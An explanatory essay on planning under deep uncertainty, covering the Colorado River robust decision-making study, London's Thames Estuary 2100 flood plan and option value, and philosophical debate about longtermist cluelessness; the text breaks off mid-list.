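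The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. A 1922 agreement divided 15 million acre-feet a year equally between an Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million. An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre one foot deep, or about 1,230 cubic metres. The river's two largest reservoirs are Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, downstream behind Hoover Dam.

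In January 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the dams, began studying whether the river could meet demand over the next 50 years. RAND joined the team in January 2012 to help identify where the system was vulnerable and compare ways to protect it.

The team combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which made 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from measurements, some from natural records of earlier climates, and others from climate models. The Bureau's simulation modeled the river and its reservoirs month by month to 2060. The team focused on two measures of success. The Upper Basin had to send downstream an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over every ten-year period, and Lake Mead had to stay above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

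The existing way of running the river failed in many of these futures. The Lower Basin was vulnerable if the long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. These conditions had occurred in the historical record, and in the climate projections, all of which were at least 2°F warmer than the past, they could occur even if rain and snow increased slightly.

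The Upper Basin's main vulnerability was a lasting decline in flow, which appeared only in the climate projections. Planners who tested the system against past flows alone would have missed it, just as the planner with three futures missed B's weakness.

The team then tested four packages of options such as desalination, wastewater reuse, and conservation by cities and farms. One package emphasised reliability and another emphasised the environment. A third combined every option in either of those two, and the fourth included only the options they shared. In each run, a simulated manager monitored the two lakes and the previous five years of flow. When these dropped below set levels, known as triggers, the manager started the next project on a list.

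In the futures with declining flow, the full package and the reliability package did the most to keep Lake Mead above its limit, at a cost of $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. The common package limited costs and had the widest support but could do less to reduce the danger.

Bloom extended the analysis in 2015. Carrying on as before led to high regret in dry futures, and building everything regardless of conditions led to high regret in wet ones. Plans that responded to the state of the river did better overall, although some still called for too little construction in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

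Bloom also simulated how fast a planner would learn which kind of future she was in. In one example, the planner starts by giving a probability of 50% to declining flow, 25% to a severe decline and 25% to everything else. The river's flow then stays near its historical average until 2020 and declines severely over the following decades. By 2040 the planner has ruled out the more favorable futures, but she still cannot be sure whether the decline is severe. Bloom found that if the probability of a severe decline is about 30%, the options in the 2012 study will probably not be enough, and the region will need larger changes such as water markets, new prices or new technologies.

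### The river since the study

The basin's governments went ahead with some of the remedies that made sense in most futures, but the reservoirs kept falling. Gardner (2026) reports in *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water* that the river's flow since 2000 has been about 20% lower than in the twentieth century. Lake Mead reached its lowest recorded level on 7 August 2026, and Lake Powell fell to its own record low about a week later. According to the Interior Department (2026), the two lakes together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

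At the end of September, Lake Mead stood at 1,038 feet, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Shrinking Lake Powell and Lake Mead Water Levels Spark New Record*. That was still 38 feet above the study's limit. Lake Powell stood at 3,518 feet, only 28 feet above the lowest level at which Glen Canyon Dam can generate electricity.

The study had correctly identified low flow and long drought as the conditions to fear. Part of this warning did not require simulations, because a river with an average flow of less than 15 million acre-feet cannot fully meet promises of 16.5 million. The simulations added details such as how long a drought the system could survive and how much each package would help.

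The study also had a gap in its measures, since neither of the team's two main ones concerned Glen Canyon Dam itself. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) lists new risks to the dam's infrastructure among the reasons for changing the rules, and explains that the dam may be unable to release the planned amount of water when Lake Powell is below 3,490 feet. Engineers already knew a good deal about how the dam worked, so the omission was probably closer to the conservationist's oversight about her moth than to the lack of a concept nobody could have had.

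### New rules for the reservoirs

The rules that have governed the two lakes since 2007 expire in 2026, and the Bureau now judges them "not robust enough". Coyote Gulch (2025) describes how the Bureau's research team in Boulder, Colorado, brought decision making under deep uncertainty into the talks about what should replace them. Robust decision making belongs to this family of methods. Researchers had already linked the Bureau's simulation to a search program that could generate and test thousands of operating policies for Lake Mead.

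Coyote Gulch adds that the river conditions tested include some that perhaps nobody can imagine. This is true only in the sense that a computer can arrange wet and dry years in an order nobody had pictured. It cannot vary a factor that nobody has put into the model.

In the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), part of the draft impact statement, analysts measured how well each proposed set of rules met its goals across a broad range of flows and identified the flows in which it was likely to fail. They did not assign probabilities to the flows because, as the Bureau explains in another part of the draft, scientists have no agreed way to do so. For the final version, analysts ran each set of rules through 400 sequences of river flow, according to RiverWare (2026). The Bureau also provided a website where anyone could design and explore operating rules.

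*Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (Myskow, 2026) reported, during the river's worst water year on record, that the seven states had still not agreed on long-term rules after four years of talks. The Bureau therefore chose a ten-year framework, under which officials will issue new operating guidelines about every two years. They can cut deliveries to the Lower Basin by up to 3 million acre-feet a year, or 40% of its share under the 1922 agreement. The Secretary of the Interior signed the framework on 21 August, along with guidelines for 2027 and 2028. The cuts fall on Arizona, California and Nevada, and *None for Utah, but big cuts for Arizona* (Hager, 2026) reports that cities around Phoenix and Tucson will suffer most.

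Short-term guidelines have option value because officials can take account of each new drought or agreement, but they also limit what the simulations can establish. The Bureau could not test the guidelines for 2029 and later because nobody had written them, so its analysts modelled a representative version. The plan's robustness will depend on what officials decide every two years. The Bureau warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs.

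Supporters of the method hope that people who disagree about the future can use it to agree on a decision. But the Colorado River states were also arguing about who should give up water, so a state could accept all 400 flow sequences and still want another state to take the cuts.

### Is good enough in most futures a sound rule?

Lempert and colleagues recommend choosing the strategy that gives an acceptable result across the widest range of futures, which philosophers call robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend a similar rule in *What Makes A Good Decision?* and warn that people who try to maximise value without reliable probabilities may be deceiving themselves.

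The main alternative is to make a best guess at the probabilities and choose the option with the highest expected value, as the philosopher John Broome recommends for climate policy. Mogensen and Thorstad think robustness is appealing because a policy that is best according to one guess may be disastrous according to others that fit the evidence equally well. Robust satisficing takes the whole range of estimates into account, whereas a planner who protected herself by looking only at the most pessimistic one would ignore all the moderate ones.

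Mogensen and Thorstad also raise the serious objection that counting the futures in which a strategy succeeds looks very much like treating all the futures as equally likely, when the method's supporters turned to it because they thought nobody knew the probabilities. Suppose a plan succeeds in 70 wet futures and fails in 30 dry ones, a success rate of 70%. If the analysts add another 100 dry futures in which it also fails, the rate falls to 35%, though nothing about the river or the plan has changed.

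Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial defence for planners who count probability estimates instead of futures. If the evidence is vague, a reasonable person's confidence may be vague too, and only the whole range of estimates represents that confidence properly. No single estimate in the range has to be the correct one, so counting them does not mean assigning each a probability of being correct. This defence does not help planners who count futures, because exactly one future will happen, and Mogensen and Thorstad accept that the objection is harder to escape in that case.

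A description of failure depends much less than a success rate does on how many dry futures the analysts happened to include. One such description is that the Lower Basin is in trouble if flow averages less than 15 million acre-feet and there is a long drought. A water manager can use that description without accepting any count of futures.

Mogensen and Thorstad use a comparison to voting to explain why planners should settle for a strategy that is good enough rather than choose the one that is best under the largest number of estimates. Suppose each of ten probability estimates counts as a vote for the climate policy that ranks highest under it, and a tax with a subsidy beats a tax alone by six votes to four. If somebody proposes two versions of the subsidy, the six votes may split three and three, and the tax alone wins. If each estimate instead counts as a vote for every policy that is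 good enough under it, most of the six will presumably count for both versions, and the tax alone will not win just because the votes were split. This argument works only if the standard is low enough for more than one policy to meet it under the same estimate.

There is little direct evidence that the rule leads to better long-term decisions. Lempert and colleagues have written that the method's benefits need empirical testing, but Mogensen and Thorstad point out that its long-run results are not yet known. Existing studies mostly examine how people use and perceive the tools. The 14-year-old Colorado study is only weak evidence either way, because nobody can observe how the river would have fared without it.

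Helgeson (2018) argues in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that methods like robust decision making help people set up a decision more than they help them choose. Decision theorists usually start from a finished table of options and outcomes, but in practice somebody first has to decide which options to consider and how to divide up the possible futures.

Helgeson illustrates this with a simplified study of Boston's water supply. The planners first decide that the reservoirs should meet demand in full with at least 95% probability in any year. They then find which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing system miss that target. This divides all future climates into "too dry" and "wet enough", and climate scientists only have to judge how likely each is, which is much easier than producing a detailed forecast. But "too dry" covers everything from a slight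 shortfall to a catastrophe, and the dividing line may not suit a different policy.

Helgeson's account fits the Colorado study better than the idea of a rule for choosing the best package. The study clearly described the dangers and what each package would cost, but the states still had to choose between the packages.

### Using the method for AI policy

Helgeson counts regulating new technologies among the decisions that involve deep uncertainty. Mogensen and Thorstad list AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and biotechnology as threats for which policy could affect people hundreds or thousands of years from now, and they assess robust satisficing as a rule for such long-term decisions.

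In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) says that 75 years of extraordinary growth in human activity have made some transformation of society inevitable. He asks how experts should help when they and the people they advise are "sure to be surprised". Under these conditions, predictions can undermine trust. He recommends using several models instead of one, continuing to learn, and working out robust solutions with the people they affect.

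These are reasons to try the method on AI, but none of them is a worked study of an AI policy. Analysts who attempted one would lack several things that the Colorado team had:

| What the analysts need | Colorado River | A law on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A simulation that the Bureau already used for long-term planning | No simulation of AI's effects on society that the main parties trust |
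| Measures of success | Mainly the flow between the basins and the level of Lake Mead | Disputed, for example between safety, economic growth and national advantage |
| Uncertain factors | River flow, demand and operating rules | Some known ones, such as the pace of progress, and others that nobody has conceived |

The missing simulation may be the least serious problem. Robalino and Lempert also lacked a proven model of energy technology, and used the one they had to explore assumptions. But they could reject any version that failed to reproduce 50 years of economic history. People have used general-purpose AI systems widely for only about four years, so a similar test would reject far fewer versions.

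Analysts can also handle some disagreement about what counts as success. Lempert and colleagues want a robust strategy to do reasonably well by several measures, so analysts could report results for safety and economic growth separately and let legislators argue about the balance. This works only for measures that somebody can already name. Analysts modeling communications markets in 1996 could have reported prices and the number of competitors, but probably not the effects of software that chooses which posts people see.

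Factors that nobody has conceived are even harder to handle, because analysts cannot vary them. Lempert and his colleagues Popper and Bankes accept that nobody can identify every relevant factor in advance. They expect people to add new futures and strategies as they learn more, which is quick if the model is easy to rerun. Anyone who thinks of the fourth future can add it to the regret table in a minute. Switching from strategy B to C is just as easy if B is a guideline that expires in two years, but it may be impossible if B is a dam.

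## The Thames flood plan and the value of keeping options open

A flood barrier is about as hard to undo as a dam, so officials who may need a new one have good reason to ask how long they can wait to decide. London already has the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich that staff close when a storm pushes the North Sea up the estuary. A disastrous flood in 1953 prompted its construction, and it opened in 1984. Engineers expected it to last until 2030.

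In 2002 the Environment Agency, the public body that runs the barrier, set up a project to plan the estuary's flood defences for the rest of the century. About 1.25 million people lived on land that the tidal Thames could flood. The planners did not know how fast the sea would rise. Their research suggested a rise of 20 to 90 cm over the next century, with a very small chance that melting polar ice would bring the total to 2 metres.

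The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) is an adaptive plan that fixes a few actions now and names the observations that will trigger later ones. It rejects building for the worst case at once as expensive and environmentally damaging, and warns of a "white elephant" if flood risk rises more slowly than predicted.

### Four routes through the century

The planners kept four main ways of protecting the estuary:

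| Route | Main works | Planners' view in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the existing defences | Raise walls and banks, and later adapt the Thames Barrier to hold back higher tides | Joint favourite |
| Store flood water | Let storm tides spill onto marshes at up to four sites, so that the barrier lasts longer | More expensive than the favourites, with doubts about reliability and safety |
| Build a new barrier | Put it downstream, at Long Reach or Tilbury | Joint favourite, at Long Reach |
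| Build a barrier with locks | Close it as often as necessary, while ships pass through the locks | The most expensive, and needed only if water levels rise more than predicted |

Early in the project, the planners allowed for extreme water levels to rise by as much as 4.2 metres this century, which might have called for something as drastic as a permanent barrage to keep out every tide. They dropped the barrage after further research lowered the worst case to 2.7 metres.

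The two favourites required the same work until 2070, so the planners saw no need to choose between them in 2012. They expected officials to decide around 2050, which left 20 years for design and construction.

The choice would stay open only if nobody built on the land that a later route might need. The planners therefore recommended a land strategy for the whole estuary, and wanted local authorities to allow for future walls, barriers and flood storage when deciding where people could build. The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) lists securing this land among the tasks up to 2035.

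The planners also wanted new walls to have foundations strong enough to carry extra height later. Such foundations cost more at first, but combining them with a better balance of repair and replacement was 10 to 20% cheaper than the other ways of improving the existing defences.

### Deciding when to act

The planners chose ten indicators to watch: average sea level, the height of storm tides, river floods, the condition of the defences, how often the barriers close, development on the floodplain, erosion, the area of mudflat and saltmarsh, land-use planning, and public attitudes to flood risk. Some of the next steps have numerical triggers, which London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists:

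| Next step | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Raise the walls upstream of the barrier | The barrier closes 50 times a year on average |
| Raise the walls downstream for the first time | The extreme water level at Southend passes 5.24 metres |
| Improve or replace the barrier, and raise the downstream walls again | The extreme water level at the barrier passes 6.5 metres |

An extreme water level here means one that the river has a 0.1% chance of reaching in any year.

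The limit on closures gives staff time to maintain the gates. Frequent closures would also harm water quality upstream and delay ships, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Once workers have raised the upstream walls, staff can let higher tides through and close the barrier less often.

The trigger is an average, so one bad year won't necessarily set it off. The barrier reached its limit for the first time in the very wet winter of 2013 to 2014, and London's mayor called for a review of the city's flood plans (Carbon Brief, *Thames Barrier’s extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans*, 2014).

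Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues turned this style of planning into a general method in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), using water management in the Rhine delta as their example. Planners first state their goals and list possible actions. For each action, they work out its tipping point, the conditions in which it would no longer meet the goals. They then draw something like a metro map, in which each line is an action and each route is a pathway that changes lines before reaching a tipping point. They choose a preferred pathway, take the early steps that keep other pathways open, and decide which signs to monitor.

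This lets people who disagree about how fast the sea will rise agree on how much rise a wall can cope with. A wall that can cope with 60 cm will last 100 years if the sea rises by 6 mm a year, and 50 years if it rises by 12 mm a year.

Planners still need a forecast to set the trigger, because work has to start before the wall fails. If a replacement takes 30 years, they should begin after 42 cm of sea level rise at the slower rate, but after only 24 cm at the faster one.

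### What the ten-year review changed

Officials check the indicators every five years and update the whole plan every ten, as the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. They published the first full update in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the main changes:

- The deadline for raising the upstream walls moved from 2065 to 2050.
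- The deadline for choosing a long-term route moved from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval.
- All the routes stayed open, because their costs and benefits now looked much closer together.
- The estimated loss of mudflat and saltmarsh fell from 1,200 hectares to 598, which officials described as a correction.

The deadline for the upstream walls was brought forward by 15 years, largely because officials had a better estimate of how often the barrier would close. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, describes a computer model that simulates many possible futures for the barrier. The model accounts for sea level, storm surges, river flow, forecast accuracy and cycles that make tides higher in some years than in others. The peaks of those cycles were part of the reason for the earlier deadline.

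The date for replacing the barrier may now move too. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of in 2070. The gates are closing more often than anyone anticipated, and officials expect 50 closures a year by 2035. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take up to 30 years to build.

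If it does take 30 years, work would have to start between 2020 and 2030 to meet the new dates, but the published deadline for choosing a route is 2040. The planners could safely postpone the choice only while their estimate of the barrier's life held, and they may have less time left than they thought. Officials had already promised to reassess all the routes by 2030, which at least gives them a chance to notice the problem.

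### Paying to decide later

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, both published in 1974, explain why it can be worth paying to postpone a decision. They consider choices such as whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. Development cannot be undone, so only someone who preserves the area can use what she learns later to decide whether to develop it. A calculation that compares only the average benefits of developing and preserving leaves out this advantage, so it makes development look better than it is. This holds even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

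A simple example shows how to calculate option value. Suppose a barrier costs 100 and will be worth 200 if the sea rises a lot (probability 0.4) or 20 if it does not (probability 0.6). A planner can build now, give up the site for good, or pay 5 to reserve the land and decide once she knows how far the sea will rise. The example ignores interest, so a cost or benefit counts equally whenever it comes.

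| Choice | Sea rises a lot (0.4) | Sea rises little (0.6) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 200 − 100 = 100 | 20 − 100 = −80 | −8 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reserve the land, then decide | 200 − 100 − 5 = 95 | −5 | 35 |

If she had to decide today, she should not build, and London would go without a very valuable barrier in four cases out of ten. Reserving the land lets her wait and build only in those cases, so it is worth doing at any price below 40.

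She does not need a precise probability either. If p is the probability that the sea rises a lot, building now is worth 180p − 80 and reserving the land is worth 100p − 5. Reserving is the best choice for any p between 5% and about 94%, and its regret is only 5 whether or not the sea rises a lot.

The calculation assumes that the planner can list what she may learn, here one of two sea levels, and knows what she would do in each case. It also assumes that whoever decides later is competent and shares her aims, and that waiting does no harm.

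The second assumption matters a great deal. If a later government builds the barrier whatever the sea does, perhaps because the reserved site makes it easy, the expected value of reserving the land falls from 35 to −13. If a later government never builds, the planner has wasted 5. (Some philosophers recommend keeping options open as a moral strategy for the very long term, when the later decision-makers would be people she knows nothing about.)

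Delay can also do harm. If a late barrier would miss a serious flood and so be worth 150 instead of 200, reserving the land would be worth only 15. On the Thames, the existing barrier protects London while officials wait, so it is reasonable to assume that delay does no harm until the gates become unreliable. That assumption would have been a bad one for CFCs, because factories kept releasing a gas that lasts about a century while chemists learned what it did.

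### When the lesson is a new concept

The planner in the example knows that she is waiting to learn how much the sea will rise, and that she would build a barrier if it rises a lot. If she were instead waiting for an idea that nobody has had yet, she could not list the things she might learn, give them probabilities or say what she would do about each, so she could not calculate a figure like 35. She also would not know what to reserve, because land at Long Reach is useful only to people who want to put something there.

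Mudflats and saltmarshes can move inland as the sea rises, but the walls along the Thames stop them, so the water eventually covers them. Conservationists call this coastal squeeze. The people who raised the walls after the 1953 flood presumably judged them by whether they kept the water out. Their successors have a duty to replace the lost habitat, and in 2012 the Environment Agency estimated that they would need 876 hectares of new habitat over the century. A planner in the 1950s who kept a strip of land free for taller walls would have prepared well for higher tides but hardly at all for the need to replace habitat.

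The other two assumptions become harder to check. Later officials who have a new concept may also have new aims. Those aims might be right, as concern for saltmarsh arguably is, but the earlier planner cannot count on these officials to use her reserved land as she intended. The planners of 2012 admitted that they could not know what institutions would exist as the 22nd century approached. It is also impossible to confirm that waiting is harmless if the harm does not yet have a name.

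A more modest rule still holds, which is to prefer reversible steps when reversibility is cheap. Suppose a mistake would cost 100 to live with, and an easily reversible design costs 2 more than a permanent one. The reversible design is worth the money if the chance of needing to undo it is above 2%. If the reversible design costs 40 more, the chance has to be above 40%. Nobody can calculate the chance of needing to undo something for a reason nobody has thought of. But a planner who has seen many large projects run into surprises can defend a guess of more than 2% much more easily than one of more than 40%.

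Spare capacity can help in a similar way. The planners found that the existing defences had more of it than anyone had understood, so they expected the barrier to last 40 years longer than its designers did. Extra height on a wall is useful whatever makes the water rise, so engineers can provide it without knowing the cause. It does not help with a problem like coastal squeeze, and may make that problem harder to fix.

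The rule does not justify avoiding all permanent works. The Thames Barrier was a large and permanent commitment, but waiting for something easier to undo would have left London exposed to another flood like that of 1953, and that risk far outweighed the benefit of reversibility.

### What a trigger can miss

An indicator chosen today can record only the kinds of change that somebody has thought to measure. This matters less when the indicator measures an effect that could have many causes. The barrier closes more often if the sea rises, rivers flood, the tides reach a peak in their cycle, or poor forecasts make staff close the gates to be safe. It would also close more often if something nobody had thought of raised the water. Scientists in Antarctica detected the ozone hole in this way, by measuring ozone before anyone could explain its loss.

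The greater danger is a change that affects none of the ten indicators. If people came to judge flood defences by something outside the ten, as once happened with saltmarsh, the plan could become a bad one even while every measurement matched expectations.

The planners tried to allow for this. Below their ten indicators, they added that officials would monitor "other changes that could affect the Plan", such as a new river crossing or a change in government policy. This is a catch-all, like the engineer's entry for an unforeseen effect of CFCs, and people could already name both of its examples. The catch-all also has no threshold, so it can lead to action only if somebody notices a change and persuades others that it matters.

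Officials can get some warning of a missing concept, but only if something they measure differs from what they predicted. When they reviewed the estuary in 2021, they found that its defences were deteriorating faster, which the Environment Agency attributes to climate change. An unexplained discrepancy that lasted for years would be better evidence of a missing concept, as the small error in Mercury's predicted orbit was for astronomers.

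Fixed review dates are useful because they make officials look at the plan again even if nothing has reached a trigger. The change to the upstream deadline in 2023 came from such a review and a better model. Reviewers may still check only what they have checked before, so it helps to ask other people. The planners added the entry for other changes after members of the public and outside organisations commented on their draft.

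## Whether any strategy is robust to outcomes nobody has imagined

The Thames planners could judge their work mainly by what happened along one estuary over about a century. Longtermists have a much larger task. They think the effects of present actions on the far future are especially important, largely because many more people, or other beings whose lives can go well or badly, may exist then than now.

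Suppose a longtermist is deciding whether to donate to a campaign for solar geoengineering. She can find estimates of how it would affect temperatures this century, but this century is a tiny part of what she cares about. Over the very long term, her gift may matter mainly because it changes the chance of human extinction or some other permanent catastrophe. That could depend on how geoengineering affects ecosystems, wars over resources and which technologies later societies are stuck with, and probably on other things she has never thought of.

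The philosopher Joe Roussos and the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni have argued that people in her position are probably unaware of the effects that matter most. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible, uses this donor as its example and calls her problem determinative unawareness, meaning that whether an action does more good than harm depends on possibilities the person deciding has not thought of or cannot grasp. Someone choosing a present for an old friend is also unaware of many possible effects, but those effects hardly ever determine whether it is a good present.

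### Why the unknown effects may not cancel out

The donor might reason that, since she has no idea whether the unknown effects are good or bad, she should treat them as cancelling out. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) attributes versions of this reply to the philosopher William MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares.

The reply would be good if she had no evidence, but she has some on each side. Unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often been harmful, which counts against the gift. But people may notice the dangers of acting more readily than the dangers of doing nothing. If so, more of the considerations she has missed will favour acting. She has no reason to think these points have exactly equal weight.

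Even a perfect balance would be hard to keep. Suppose she learns that geoengineering might start wars over who controls the temperature. This could mean that she has missed many more dangers, or that she has now found the main one. As DiGiovanni argues, a discovery like this should change her view of the remaining unknowns, so they would no longer balance. But she has no good way to work out how far to change it, or even in which direction.

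### From vague outcomes to a range of values

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, develops this into an argument about expected value. Applied to the donor, it has four steps:

1. She lists the outcomes she can describe, however roughly, and adds a catch-all.
2. She breaks each outcome into more specific versions and gives each version a value.
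3. She collects all the sets of probabilities for those versions that her evidence allows, because she cannot justify picking one.
4. She calculates the gift's expected value under each set. The result is a range instead of a single number.

Suppose her rough outcome is "countries use geoengineering for centuries". In a good version, cooler weather prevents wars over food and water, and the gift does 60 units more good than keeping the money. In a bad version, countries fight over the temperature, and the gift does 40 units more harm. If p is the probability of the good version, the gift is worth:

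60p − 40(1 − p) = 100p − 40

Her evidence rules out values of p below 20% or above 70%, but gives her no reason to favor any value in that range over another. A second sponsor then offers a guaranteed bonus of 5 units of benefit if she gives.

| Probability of the good version | Gift compared with keeping the money | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −20 | −15 |
| 40% | 0 | 5 |
| 70% | 30 | 35 |

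Under DiGiovanni's rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every set of probabilities. The difference in expected value between giving and keeping the money runs from −20 to +30, so neither is better. The bonus raises the range to between −15 and +35, which still includes both negative and positive values. A bonus of any size would be enough to decide between two exactly equal options, but here it would have to be more than 20.

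Two options can sometimes be compared even when their expected values span wide ranges. Suppose one charity's expected value runs from 0 to 50, depending on which set of probabilities is used, and a second charity's is 5 lower under every set. The second charity's range, −5 to 45, overlaps almost completely with the first's, but the first charity is clearly better.

The midpoint of the donor's probabilities is an unreliable guide because the ends of her range are rough too. The midpoint is 45%, which makes the gift worth 5. If she had set the upper limit at 50% instead of 70%, the midpoint would be 35% and the gift would be worth −5. In DiGiovanni's view, thinking harder would not lead her to a true value within the range, because her evidence doesn't determine one.

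She still has to give or not give, but having to choose is not a reason to choose one option over the other. A shopper who has to pick one of two identical tins has no reason to prefer either. This is a reply to some critics, who conclude that the options must be comparable because she has to choose between them.

Economists have another objection, called a money pump. Suppose the donor has the gift with its bonus and swaps it for keeping the money, since neither is better. She then swaps keeping the money for the gift without its bonus, since again neither is better. The two swaps leave her 5 units worse off. DiGiovanni answers that this argument relies on an implausible principle called decision-tree separability, which roughly requires her to make each choice without regard to the options she has already given up. She can avoid the loss by remembering the bonus and refusing the second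 swap. This seems right, and refusing doesn't require her to rank giving against keeping the money.

### Why the range might be so wide

These calculations depend on the assumption that the range includes both positive and negative values. DiGiovanni gives two main reasons to expect this when people try to count every effect on everyone.

The possibilities people think of are a biased sample. Which ones occur to a donor depends on her interests, her friends, her reading and which ideas are fashionable among longtermists. She may also prefer arguments that make her own projects look worthwhile, or be too afraid of causing harm. To correct for these biases, she would have to estimate how likely she was to think of each possibility, including those she has not thought of.

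Even the outcomes a decision-maker can describe are very coarse. She could divide the future more finely, but ten yes-or-no questions already produce 1,024 categories, more than she could assess carefully. Each would still contain good and bad versions that she would have to weigh against each other.

DiGiovanni's example is AI control, meaning methods of stopping AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. It may prevent a disaster, but it may also make AI companies complacent. DiGiovanni supposes that working on it could change the probability that AI takes power permanently and colonises space by anything from a fall of two percentage points to a rise of one. DiGiovanni admits that these figures are "pulled out of thin air", but argues that nobody can justify a narrower range. The burden of proof therefore matters, because invented figures give no reason to change the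 mind of a reader who thinks that AI control could hardly ever increase the danger.

### Greaves and MacAskill's replies

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who wrote one of the main defences of longtermism, illustrate the problem of unawareness with a would-be longtermist in the Middle Ages. This person might well have overlooked the enormous benefits of science and tried to help the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. People today may be making mistakes just as large.

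Greaves and MacAskill reply that this is much like ordinary ignorance. Someone who bets on a horse might bet differently if she knew it was ill, but that doesn't make her bet irrational given what she knew. Similarly, new ideas might change the donor's expected values, but she can still decide rationally using the ideas she has. By this standard, the medieval longtermist may have been rational but badly mistaken.

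DiGiovanni answers that the gambler knows what she is uncertain about. She can describe a win and a loss and say how much each is worth to her, whereas the donor cannot fully describe the outcomes she must weigh. This difference is real but cannot be the whole answer, because people often make reasonable choices about outcomes they cannot describe. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone who goes to a film festival partly hoping to discover kinds of film she has never heard of. She can compare this with staying at home because she has enjoyed such discoveries before, but the donor has no similar experience of improving the very long-term future.

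Greaves and MacAskill also suggest using a catch-all, but they do not explain how the donor should choose its value. An engineer assessing CFCs could at least look at what had happened with earlier industrial chemicals. The donor has no past cases to base an estimate on, because nobody has observed the effects of a decision over a million years.

Some longtermists have looked for such cases in history. The writer Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who could have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection and good institutions were worth promoting. These guesses hold up much better than the medieval one, and Tomasik thinks they may still be good now. But two centuries are a short time for a longtermist, and the altruist of 1800 dealt with human societies not so different from today's. Successful guesses are also easy to pick out afterwards. A fair test would need to cover what altruists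 in 1800 actually recommended, including the advice that turned out badly.

Greaves and MacAskill think the imprecision is much too small to undermine their case. For example, they do not believe any reasonable set of estimates would include one as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on reducing AI risk. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly understates how likely such efforts are to backfire. The disagreement is more about evidence than logic, because if every reasonable estimate is positive, Greaves and MacAskill can accept DiGiovanni's rule for comparing options and still recommend the work.

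### Does it help to keep options open?

Longtermists who accept that they cannot foresee what will matter often recommend keeping options open for later generations. They would try to prevent extinction or a permanent dictatorship, since either would stop later, better-informed people from choosing a different course.

DiGiovanni uses Anni Leskelä's distinction to show that such a plan can fail in two ways. A goal has outcome robustness if achieving it would do more good than harm once all its effects are counted. An action has implementation robustness if it advances its goal and has no side effects large enough to outweigh the benefit.

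Both matter to the donor if she supports geoengineering to give later generations more time. Her goal is outcome-robust only if those generations use the time well enough to justify any harm the project does. Reserving land for a Thames barrier was likewise worthwhile only if later officials used the land sensibly. The donor's successors may live thousands of years from now, have values she would find repugnant, and share the universe with sentient machines whose welfare she does not know how to assess.

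Even if the goal is sound, geoengineering might not achieve it. It could buy time, or it could leave later generations with a programme they cannot safely stop, because ending it suddenly while greenhouse gas levels remained high would cause rapid warming. It could also preserve some options while making a major war more likely.

Suppose we know that keeping humanity's options open is worth 1,000 units, but the gift could change the chance of doing so by anything from −1 to +2 percentage points. The gift is then worth between −10 and 20 units. Its value has the same range if we know that it raises the chance by 2 points, but open options could be worth anything from −500 to 1,000 units. Research into how geoengineering works could reduce the uncertainty about the gift's effect on the chance, but would do little to reduce the uncertainty about the value of open options, which depends on what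 people do with their freedom.

Greaves and MacAskill suggest that people who doubt whether preventing extinction is good could try to prevent other kinds of lock-in. But almost anything that makes a permanent dictatorship less likely probably also changes the chance of extinction, so the same doubt applies. It also applies to donors who save their money or pay for research so that wiser successors can decide. If a donor cannot say whether it is good for those successors to exist, she will struggle to say whether it is good to make them richer. This objection is weaker for small, careful steps. Putting money aside for a decade has fewer side effects than a campaign to change the climate, although an impartial altruist would still have to weigh the good the money could have done in the meantime.

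Some discoveries could make the goal of preventing extinction outcome-robust. In a hypothetical example from the forum essay on the donor, scientists learn that civilisations likely to do more harm than good usually die out before they industrialise. Humanity has already industrialised, so this would be evidence that its future is worth protecting, even for someone who could not describe it. Nobody has made such a discovery, but the example shows that people can sometimes learn whether to expect good or harm without learning the details.

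### The 2026 essay competition

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum invited essays attacking DiGiovanni's argument, and it devoted a week in August to discussing them. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists the published entries. The target was a summary in which DiGiovanni restates the argument as three premises:

- **Normative:** to prefer one action to another because of its consequences for everyone, a person needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
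- **Conceptual:** if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no such grounds.
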